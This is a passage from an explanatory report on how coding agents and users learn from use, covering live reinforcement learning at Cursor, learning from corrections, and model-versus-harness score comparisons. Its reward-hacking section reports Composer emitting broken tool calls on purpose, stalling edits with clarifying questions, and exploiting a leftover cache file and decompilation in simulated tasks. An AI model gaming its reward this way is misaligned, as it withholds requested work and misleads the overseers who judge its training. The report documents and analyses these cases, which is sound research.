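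The rate of pushback stayed roughly level from January to September, which is just as hard to interpret. Users have less to correct as they learn to write better requests, but they correct more as they learn to spot mistakes. Anthropic's interruption figures suggest that the second effect is real. New users also kept joining, so a flat average could hide large changes in individual users' behavior.

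One trend seems to conflict with the idea that users are good experimenters. The share of sessions that were vibe coded, meaning the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, rose from 18.3% in February to 52.6% in early September, according to the project's website (SWE-chat, 2026). Baumann and colleagues found that these sessions cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when the user and agent wrote the code together. They also introduced about three times as many detected security weaknesses per line. People may have good reasons for the switch, such as being able to build things they couldn't write themselves. But trial and error improves the things that users notice, and a user sees at once that the agent has done the typing but may never see the security weakness.

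A better test of learning would follow individual users over time. SWE-chat has 589 users, 78% of whom contributed more than one session, but Baumann and colleagues report no learning curve for each user. A researcher could use repeated sessions from the same person to check whether a developer who typed "use make test here" on Monday had to type it again on Thursday. If the correction disappeared, the researcher could not tell why from the log alone. The developer might have put the command in the opening request, or a new version of the agent might have started finding it without help. The repository's history is also public, so the researcher could at least check whether someone had added a line to its instruction file in between.

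### Can users tell what helps?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in the first half of 2025 by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they already knew well, and the trial randomly determined whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it.

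The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before the trial they predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. They made this mistake even though they were experts working on familiar code and could observe their own speed. A developer in that position would recommend the tool to colleagues in good faith, along with whatever way of using it had felt fastest.

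Inexperience with the tool may explain the slowdown, since most of the developers used Cursor and many were new to it. But they showed no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, which fits with the skill taking a long time to learn, but one person is very weak evidence.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). This is only weak evidence that the returning developers had learned something between the trials, because the intervals overlap heavily and both include zero. The agents of late 2025 were also much better than the tools in the first trial, which would have helped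 anyone.

The comparison in the second experiment was also hard to keep fair, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR concluded that the estimates probably understate the benefit and began changing the design. This kind of selection makes the value of practice hard to measure, because the people who have learned most from a tool are the least willing to be randomly assigned to work without it.

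The first trial's figures are therefore of little use for judging current agents. The gap between what its developers believed and the measured times is the more lasting result, because a better agent does not make a user better at estimating how long the same task would have taken without it.

### From a private trick to a product feature

A trick, good or bad, can spread far beyond the person who found it. A developer who gets better results by asking for a plan first may make a habit of it. If colleagues ask about it, the habit becomes a line in the team's instruction file, where anyone can object to it. If it is useful beyond one project, somebody packages it as a skill. Using skills is now routine, and agents used at least one in 28% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat. People also describe their methods in public posts, and the developers in SWE-chat publish their entire sessions,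 so anyone can read exactly what they typed.

Each step reaches more people but leaves out some of the circumstances in which the trick worked. A reader of a public post doesn't know how large the author's project was or which model the author used, and can't easily ask. The trick may also spread because it is easy to describe or comes from somebody well known, neither of which is a sign that it works.

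In the last step, the toolmaker builds the trick into the product, so users no longer have to know about it. Tool search in Claude Code is a publicly documented example. Users can connect the agent to outside services, such as a database or an issue tracker, through small programs that follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each program offers the model a set of tools, and Claude Code used to load every tool's description at the start of each session. Heavy users found that this took up much of the context window before any work had begun. On the project's public issue tracker, they documented set-ups with seven or more of these programs that used over 67,000 tokens, about a third of the usual 200,000-token window.

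To get around this, some users switched programs off and on by hand depending on the job, and others wrote software that fetched a description only when the agent needed it. They also asked Anthropic to build in this "lazy loading". In January 2026 the company released tool search, which it described as one of the most requested features on the tracker. When tool descriptions would take up more than 10% of the context window, the harness leaves them out and lets the model search for the tools it needs. By September, SWE-chat had recorded 11,144 tool searches and 27,327 uses of MCP tools.

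Users clearly supplied evidence that the problem was common and serious, including measurements from set-ups more extreme than most people had yet built. But Anthropic didn't necessarily take the design from them. In November 2025 it had already released a form of tool search to programmers who build their own agents on Claude, so its engineers were working on the same problem.

Users' habits prompted another change in Claude Code, auto mode, which relied much less on their suggestions. Claude Code used to ask permission before many of its actions. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97% of these requests, and takes this as a sign that many were clicking through without reading. On most of the company's plans, Claude Code now decides about routine actions itself. Anthropic adds that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more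 pull requests (proposed code changes), but people chose whether to turn it on, and the more productive ones may have been quicker to do so.

With auto mode as the new default, beginners work without approval requests, as experienced users had already chosen to do. But experienced users had also learned to watch the agent and judge when to interrupt it, and beginners can't learn that from a change of settings. Anthropic argues that the automatic check does better than a person who approves everything by reflex. That may well be right for dangerous commands, but the check wouldn't help a beginner notice that the agent is building the wrong thing.

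Features like these also make it harder to measure what users gain from practice. Once tool search exists, knowing which programs to switch off no longer helps, so veterans lose that part of their lead. A smaller gap between veterans and newcomers in a future study might mean that users had stopped learning, or that toolmakers had become quicker at building what users learn into the tools.

### An older theory of learning from use

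Economists studied this kind of learning long before AI. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), Nathan Rosenberg distinguished learning by doing, which happens as a manufacturer makes more of a product, from "learning by using", which begins only after customers start using the product. Some properties of a complex machine show up only after long use. Airlines, for example, learned from experience how long a jet engine could safely run between overhauls. Rosenberg called such knowledge disembodied when it changes how people operate and maintain the machine, and embodied when it leads the manufacturer to alter the design.

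Eric von Hippel argued that users often do the designing. In a 1976 study of scientific instruments, he found that users had built and tested the first version of about 80% of the most important improvements, and that manufacturers came in later. He later used the term "lead users" for people who face a need well before the rest of the market and stand to gain a lot from solving it. He also explained that knowledge of a need is often "sticky", or hard to transfer, so the person who has it tends to solve the problem.

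Much of this applies directly to coding agents. In Rosenberg's terms, a user's habits and a team's instruction file are disembodied knowledge, and a change to the harness is embodied knowledge. The people with seven MCP programs were lead users, who hit the context window's limit before most customers knew it existed. At Anthropic, the lead users work alongside the people who build the product. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce, and that employees have responded by building their own tools to keep track of the agents.

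The theory's assumption that the product stays the same fits AI agents less well. An airline could apply what it had learned about an engine for years. The next release of a coding agent may remove the quirks a user has learned or add new ones, and an instruction written for the old model can then do harm. Disembodied knowledge about agents loses value quickly, unless it concerns the user's own project or how to specify and check work in general.

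Information about use has also become less sticky. An instrument maker in the 1970s had to visit laboratories to find out what scientists were doing with its products. A toolmaker with permission to read sessions can see every failed command. Kiro's team found its file-search fault this way, although an individual user would have seen only an agent taking a few turns too many. Pooled records also solve the problem of sample size, because 700 attempts are too many for one developer but a small part of a day's traffic for a popular agent.

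Some knowledge is as hard to transfer as ever. A session log ends when the developer closes the window, so it doesn't record whether the code failed in use a month later or whether a different feature would have suited the customers better. The developer finds these things out, and the toolmaker learns of them only if the developer comes back and types them in.

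## How does use get back into the model's weights?

Lessons from use can reach a model's weights by four routes. Users' reactions to live sessions can serve as the score in reinforcement learning. Work that users have corrected can become examples for the model to imitate. Engineers can build practice tasks and tests around the model's failures. The code and writing that people publish can end up in the next pretraining run. The delay ranges from a few hours to about a year, and some routes preserve much more of the original lesson than others.

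### Reinforcement learning on live sessions

The fullest public account of live training comes from Cursor, whose own coding model is called Composer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
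2. The company collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards. It doesn't publish the formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes.
3. Training adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to make sure that nothing has become much worse.
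5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes live and its sessions supply the data for the next cycle.

Cursor also trains Composer on simulated coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues say they added live sessions because a simulation can copy a user's computer quite faithfully, but copying the user is much harder.

Cursor checked the results with an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which different users get different versions. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency (waiting time) fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own comparisons, and Jackson and colleagues don't give baselines, sample sizes, error margins or the number of cycles that produced the gains. If the test covered even a month of checkpoints at full pace, about 144, the average gain per checkpoint was tiny.

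Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, contains no newer comparison of this kind, although Cursor still says it ships an improved checkpoint several times a day.

Cursor first used the technique on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains it with a simplified reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the user has a probability $p$ of accepting, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

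$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so a suggestion is worth showing only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) suggests that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer bad ones. That is worth having, since every wrong suggestion is a distraction, but it doesn't mean that the model had learned to write better code.

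RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same loop, in which a new model goes live only if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate.

In the `make test` example, the live signals would be mixed, because the developer kept the agent's edit, which counts in the model's favour, but typed a correction, which counts against it. Both signals are accurate, since the edit was right and the test command was wrong, but a single score for the whole session wouldn't separate them. One session also has almost no effect among billions of tokens. Training will make the model more likely to check how a project runs its tests only if many developers type similar corrections.

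### Why the data should come from the version being trained

Tab's cycle took only 1.5 to 2 hours, and there is a mathematical reason for the hurry. Cursor trains both models with policy gradient methods. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $R(s,a)$ be the reward. The change in the weights that raises the average reward $J$ fastest is

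$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

For each action the model took, training computes which change to the weights would make that action more likely. It then moves the weights that way if the reward was positive and the opposite way if it was negative. Training averages these changes over actions the model takes with its current weights, so once the weights change, the recorded actions come from an earlier version of the model.

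Suppose the old version started with `pytest` in 90% of sessions and `make test` in 10%, while the updated version picks each half the time. The old logs contain too many sessions that start with `pytest`. A developer can correct for this by weighting each session by the new version's probability of making the same choice divided by the old version's, which gives $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for `make test` and $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for `pytest`. That works for a single choice, but a coding session contains many, and their weights multiply. If the new version is just 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 recorded steps, the session gets a weight of $1.1^{50} \approx 117$, and a handful of such sessions can outweigh the rest.

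Old logs also lack mistakes that only the new version makes, so training on them can't correct those mistakes. Jackson and colleagues add that training on old data makes a behaviour more likely to go past the point where it helps.

Live rewards therefore go out of date, and keeping them current will be harder as agents take on longer jobs. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to return to the user every few hours or less often. The feedback should be clearer because the user will be judging finished work, but there will be less of it.

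### Reward hacking in the live loop

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer's reward rose, or avoided falling, for the wrong reason.

The first involved tool calls. Composer sometimes produces a call that the tool can't process, and Cursor originally discarded those examples from training. Composer then began to produce broken calls deliberately, as Jackson and colleagues put it, on tasks it was likely to fail, because a broken call never led to a negative reward. The discarded examples can't have reinforced this habit directly. Instead, each penalised failure probably made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, outputs that training never penalised, including broken calls, became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

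In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it faced no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became a worse choice than editing. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if nobody had stepped in. The team caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

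The incentive resembles Tab's. If doing nothing scores zero, the model does best by acting only when its expected score is above zero. This was intended for Tab, because the programmer hadn't asked for anything, but it leads an agent to stall when its user has requested a change.

This also makes the A/B test harder to interpret. Users will keep a larger share of edits from a model that attempts only safe ones, so the 2.28% rise would be more convincing if Cursor had published how often each version made edits.

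Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in live training because real users want their work done and will object, while in simulation cheating just produces a higher score. That is true of faults that users notice and dislike. But Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring, not complaints, with catching the second case. A user has little reason to complain about a sensible-sounding question and is even less likely to object to flattery.

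### Learning from the content of a correction

A reward is a single number, so the user replies "use `make test` here" and "this is useless" can have the same effect on training. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to also use the content of the reply. The system, named after the open-source agent OpenClaw, extracts two signals from whatever follows each of the agent's actions, such as a user's reply or a tool's output.

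The evaluative signal records how well the action went. If the user repeats a question, for instance, the earlier answer was probably unsatisfactory. A separate judge model rates the action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neutral (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward.

The directional signal records what the agent should have done differently. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the same model would then have been to produce each possible token $v$. The difference from the original probability,

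$$\Delta(v) = \log \pi(v \mid s, \text{hint}) - \log \pi(v \mid s),$$

is positive for tokens that the hint makes more likely, and training then makes them more likely without the hint. To stop extreme values from destabilising training, the system limits $\Delta$ to between −1 and 1 in the experiments on personal agents.

For example, treat each test command as one token, and suppose that without the hint the agent would choose `pytest` 90% of the time and `make test` 10% of the time. With the hint, the probabilities are 5% and 95%. Then $\Delta$ is about 2.25 for `make test` and −2.89 for `pytest`, and the limits reduce these to 1 and −1. The update targets the choice of command and doesn't penalize the edit, which was fine. In effect, it moves the hint's information from the context window into the weights.

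Wang and colleagues tested this with three users simulated by a larger language model: a student who didn't want homework answers to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The table gives the average number of sessions before the agent began a run of three sessions in which its first reply suited the user. Mem0 and Cognee store what they learn outside the model and leave its weights unchanged.

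| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative signal only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directional signal only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The two signals work much better together. Useful corrections are informative but fairly rare, while nearly every turn gives some sign of whether the user was happy.

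Training does less well in the comparison with memory. When each user had a separate model, changing the weights took as long as storing notes, and for the student it took longer (19.2 sessions, compared with 13.4 for Mem0). Training had a clear advantage only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the three preferences are related. Training also leaves the context window free.

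The test is also very easy. The teaching assistant, for instance, counted any grading response of at least 100 tokens as detailed enough. Real users' preferences are harder to detect, and users state them less consistently, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how much a real user would gain.

### Corrected work as examples to imitate

When a user fixes a model's output, the result is a better answer that a developer can train on directly. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, did this with a code-completion model used by programmers at Tencent Cloud:

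1. When the editor requests a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor.
2. The model makes a suggestion, and the programmer accepts it, changes it or ignores it and keeps typing.
3. The system waits until the programmer moves to another file or alters the surrounding code. It then takes whatever now fills the gap as the code the programmer wanted.
4. A stronger language model trims this to a length that would have made a good suggestion, since the programmer may have gone on to write much more. Further checks remove errors, passwords and doubtful cases.
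5. Training raises the probability of the trimmed code $y$ given the original surroundings, by minimising $-\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, \text{suffix}, y_{<t})$.

Some of the examples are empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. At the scale of the main experiment, one empty example for every ten others worked best. With too many, the model made suggestions too rarely.

Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the model's share of the code rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. When Dong and colleagues deployed the model to users outside the company, its acceptance rate was 37.55%, compared with 25.01% for the version without this training, and its share of the code was 40.58%, compared with 36.05%. So the benefit extended beyond the programmers who supplied the data. But acceptance rose by a much larger proportion than the model's share of the code,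 which suggests that, as with Tab, much of the improvement may have come from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

Data was plentiful. More than 10,000 daily users made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day, while the main training set held 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests. The model improved over the five months as engineers got better at extracting, trimming and mixing examples. In a separate test on Python, scores also improved as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, so quantity helps too, but most of the work was finding good examples in the logs.

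Corrected examples stay useful much longer than live rewards. A good piece of code is a good answer no matter which model made the first attempt, so a developer can store it and use it to train later models. The main risk is that the corrected code isn't good. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer's final version may be a quick workaround, which training would teach the model to write.

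Echo covers only code completion, and Dong and colleagues leave coding agents to future work. For an agent, the `make test` session could become a training example in which the input is everything up to the first test run and the correct output is `make test`. If the agent had already opened the project's Makefile, which defines the command, the model could learn to use the commands it finds there. Otherwise, it would mostly learn to guess `make test`, which will be wrong in many other projects.

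### Practice tasks and tests built from failures

Engineers can also build new training tasks around the skill the session showed to be missing, without putting the user's words in the training data. After enough corrections like the one about `make test`, they might build projects whose tests fail unless the agent first finds the right command, then reward attempts that get the tests running.

Composer learns most of its basic skills in simulation. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model has to be good before live training can start, because otherwise nobody will use it and give feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for the training, calls live training "the cherry on top".

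Simulation also provides more information about each task, because the model can attempt the same one 16 or 128 times. Training can then compare the reward $r_i$ for each attempt with the average of all $n$:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j.$$

A positive $A_i$ means that the attempt went better than the model's usual attempt at that task. A live user makes a request once, so if the attempt fails, it's hard to tell whether the model did badly or the task was difficult.

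Use affects these simulations mainly through the choice of tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the training mix reflects what people most often do with the product. Engineers also watch for unwanted behavior during training and add rewards to discourage it. For example, Composer at one stage began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

CursorBench comes from use more directly, because its tasks are real coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. Its requests are shorter than those in public benchmarks (a median of 390 characters, versus 1,185–3,055), and the changes are much larger (a median of 181 lines, versus 7–10 in two versions of SWE-bench). One task starts with a brief complaint that a job was reported as failed even though its later attempts had succeeded. The agent has to trace this to a bug in a build tool, despite misleading warnings in the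 logs about unrelated problems. Cursor updates the benchmark as its engineers give agents bigger tasks. A benchmark like this influences the weights even if nobody trains on it, because Cursor won't release a checkpoint that does much worse on it.

A benchmark also stops being a fair test if its contents get into the training data. *Model Drop*, a newsletter post, reports that the training data for Grok 4.5, a later model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code. The company removed the model's CursorBench scores from the announcement.

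For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. In some of them, an agent removed a feature from a working project, and the model had to rebuild it so that the original tests passed. Cursor also used a method much like OpenClaw-RL's directional signal. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the training system inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards what it would have done with the reminder.

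Reward hacking happened in simulation too. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and deciphered its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself. There was no user to object, and Cursor relied on automated monitoring to find these cases.

Training in simulation may also extend what a model can do. The optimised harnesses that Kim and colleagues studied mostly made models more reliable on tasks they could already sometimes solve. Cursor found that training Composer 2 raised both its average success rate and its best result over several attempts. Cursor measured this on its own held-out tasks, so the finding isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' results, but it gives some reason to think that training can add abilities that a better harness would not.

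### Published code and writing

Training on private sessions depends on users' settings and contracts, but anyone can contribute to a future model by publishing something. Developers collect public text and code in bulk, filter it and use it in the next pretraining run.

Gwern Branwen, who publishes essays and technical notes on his website, sees this as a reason to work in public. If people put their notes and documentation where developers will collect them, each new model will know more about their work from the start, and they can still supply the rest in the context window. He thinks this already counts as continual learning. People can also improve the material as they go. Someone has used Claude to write unofficial documentation for the design of Branwen's website, and Branwen would like to use it to improve his own documentation, then regenerate it with later models.

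The drawback is the delay. In early 2026, Branwen was using Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ended in May 2025, so the delay was approaching a year. He expected the model to have learned some of his main writing on AI but not his newer documentation or manual of style, both of which he still had to supply. He expects the delay to shrink as developers release models more often and train them on more recent data.

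Branwen expected this but did not measure it, and he may be an unusually favourable case. Models tend to retain information better when it appears many times in the training data, and people quote and link to his essays far more than the notes for an ordinary software project.

If the `make test` project is public, its AGENTS.md could be part of the next pretraining run. The model probably wouldn't memorize that one line, and doesn't need to, because the agent can read the file. But the model could learn from tens of thousands of similar files that projects often have their own test commands, and where to look for them.

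Public text also includes a growing amount of material written by models, which creates problems, and it leaves out much of the work people do. Dong and colleagues argue that most expert problem-solving is never published, which helps explain why companies want records of private sessions.

### How much of the training comes from use?

Developers disclose very little about this, and most of the figures they publish measure other things. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that after users discovered this, a Cursor vice-president said only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from that base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor said 85% of the computation went to further training and reinforcement learning, according to The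 Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. These figures separate Moonshot's contribution from Cursor's, but not live sessions from simulated tasks or ordinary code. Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal in his interview.

Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it as SpaceXAI's first release since acquiring Cursor. Cursor says the model's training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" from real interactions between developers and agents. Without the size of the whole training set, the share that came from Cursor is unclear. Three trillion tokens would be 30% of a ten-trillion-token run but 6% of a fifty-trillion-token one. Session logs also contain a lot of existing code that the agent only read, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much users taught the model.

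Lessons can also pass from one model to another without the original session data. Canadian Lawyer's *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* reports that Cursor used Composer 2.5 to help develop Grok 4.5. Anything Composer had learned from its users could have influenced Grok 4.5, and counting usage data would not capture that influence.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* is vaguer. It reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for the company's code suggestions after work "driven by developer feedback", which could mean anything from survey answers to training on every click.

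Even the exact share of usage data in a model's training data would not show how much it improved the model, since a small amount of good data can matter more than a large amount of ordinary code. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the usage data. Echo's comparison on external users comes close to this for a small completion model, and Cursor's A/B test does something similar for live training. For a model the size of Grok 4.5, only the developer could run the comparison, and it would have to pay for a second training run.

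## How much of a measured gain comes from the model, and how much from what surrounds it?

Running the same weights in different harnesses is much cheaper than a second training run. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems on puzzles people can solve without special knowledge, did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

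### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

The two harnesses differed in what Astra retained from one action to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

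ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Four of them show the pattern (scores in %):

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, since Astra did best at max effort in one harness and at high effort in the other. Changing the harness raised the score by 36 to 80 points, depending on the effort setting. These gaps may understate the harness's effect, because a score near 100% leaves little room for improvement. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

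Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no hidden reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without hidden reasoning, the model has to write its reasoning in its notes, which this harness keeps.

ARC Prize concluded that the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the context management its developer built for it. ARC Prize will now publish both kinds of score. It still thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, and it does not claim that Astra is such a system.

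Many readers missed the distinction between the model and its harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but the comparison that spread had changed both the model and the harness.

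### The crossed test

To separate the two changes, one can run the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. Suppose a crossed test of this kind gives these scores:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 |
| New model | 55 | 75 |

Changing both adds 35 points. If the model changes first, it adds 15 points and the harness then adds 20. If the harness changes first, it adds 10 and the model then adds 25. Nothing in the scores makes one order more correct than the other. A common compromise is to average each component's gain over the two orders, which gives the model 20 points and the harness 15. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

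The average hides how much the two depend on each other. Ten of the 35 points appear only when both have changed:

$$75 - 55 - 50 + 40 = 10.$$

Averaging credits five of these points to the model and five to the harness, but a team that adopts the new model and keeps its old harness gains 15 points, not 20. The averages would be the same if the old model had scored 55 in the new harness and the new model 60 in the old one. In that case, the model would add 20 points and the harness 15, whichever was upgraded first, with no joint gain. Because the averages don't distinguish these cases, anyone deciding what to upgrade needs all four scores.

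For the comparison of Sol and Astra, ARC Prize's report does not include Sol's score in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar test the company ran in July. Preserving Sol's reasoning and compacting its conversations raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, but on a different, public set of games. If Sol gained the same 25 points on ARC Prize's set, it would score about 33%. Averaging over the two orders of changing the model and the harness would then attribute about 61 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9% to the model and about 31 to the harness.

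A different harness could reverse this split. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, and TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which the same model cleared every level. If a harness like that also took Sol to 99.9%, the model's average share of the same 92 points would fall to about 27. Nvidia's harness may be of little use outside these games, but the example shows that any figure for the harness's contribution applies only to the particular harness used.

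### What real comparisons have found

Researchers tried to put a value on such gains before coding agents were common. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding and picking the best of several answers. To compare them, they asked how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. If $f(C)$ is the score of a model trained with computation $C$, and $g(C)$ is its score once the technique is added, the "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor $k$ for which

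$$f(kC) = g(C).$$

Most of the techniques came out above 5, and some above 20. These were estimates from published results, and some of the techniques involve a small amount of extra training. The method also measures a technique's value only for the model it was tested on. In the invented example, that value is the step from 40 to 50, and the method can't show whether the technique would add 10 points or 20 to the next model's score.

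Several publications from 2026 contain enough scores to compare every combination of the models and harnesses they cover. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) quotes results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) for two models, each in a generalist harness and in SWE-Agent, which is built for software work. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Planner-Agent*, describe a phone assistant from Alibaba and test its model before and after training, with and without a harness that stores and retrieves memories. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The table gives scores in %, and its last column shows the gain that appears only when both the model and the harness change.

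| Change of model and harness | Neither | Harness only | Model only | Both | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents*: GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, generalist harness to SWE-Agent | 12 | 46 | 34 | 68 | 0 |
| Qu and colleagues: untrained to trained 27B model, no harness to memory harness, short histories (LoCoMo) | 94.4 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 0.1 |
| The same change, very long histories (BEAM-10M) | 23.1 | 65.5 | 22.0 | 67.2 | 2.8 |
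| Liu and Han: Qwen3.8-27B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode | 79.3 | 70.1 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 11.0 |

In the HAL results, SWE-Agent adds 34 points with either model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 22 points in either harness, so it doesn't matter which change is made first. On BEAM-10M, the harness accounts for about 44 points and training for almost none. Its questions concern histories far longer than the 256,000 tokens these models could take in at once, and only the harness could search the whole record. On LoCoMo, the models already did well without help, and neither the harness nor training made much difference.

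The last row has a large joint gain with a likely cause. Switching to the DeepSeek model adds 2.5 points in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool, but 13.5 points in OpenCode, a full product. Liu and Han found that the Qwen model often hit the limit on response length, and that OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue after a cut-off. Cut-offs ended 34 of Qwen's attempts, and all but one of those failed. When they raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This suggests that cut-offs caused some of the failures, but the increase isn't statistically significant (p = 0.076).

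That row is an extreme case from Liu and Han's data. Their most useful step was to rerun unchanged combinations, since agents don't give the same result every time. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. On the larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points across four models (90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2), although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much introductory text with every call. The harnesses differed more in cost, by up to four times for one model.

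Random variation affects the joint gain more than the model's average contribution. If each of the four scores used to calculate them has an independent standard error of $\sigma$, the average contribution has a standard error of $\sigma$ and the joint gain has one of $2\sigma$. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified had standard deviations above 1.5 points. With one run per combination, a joint gain smaller than about 6 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

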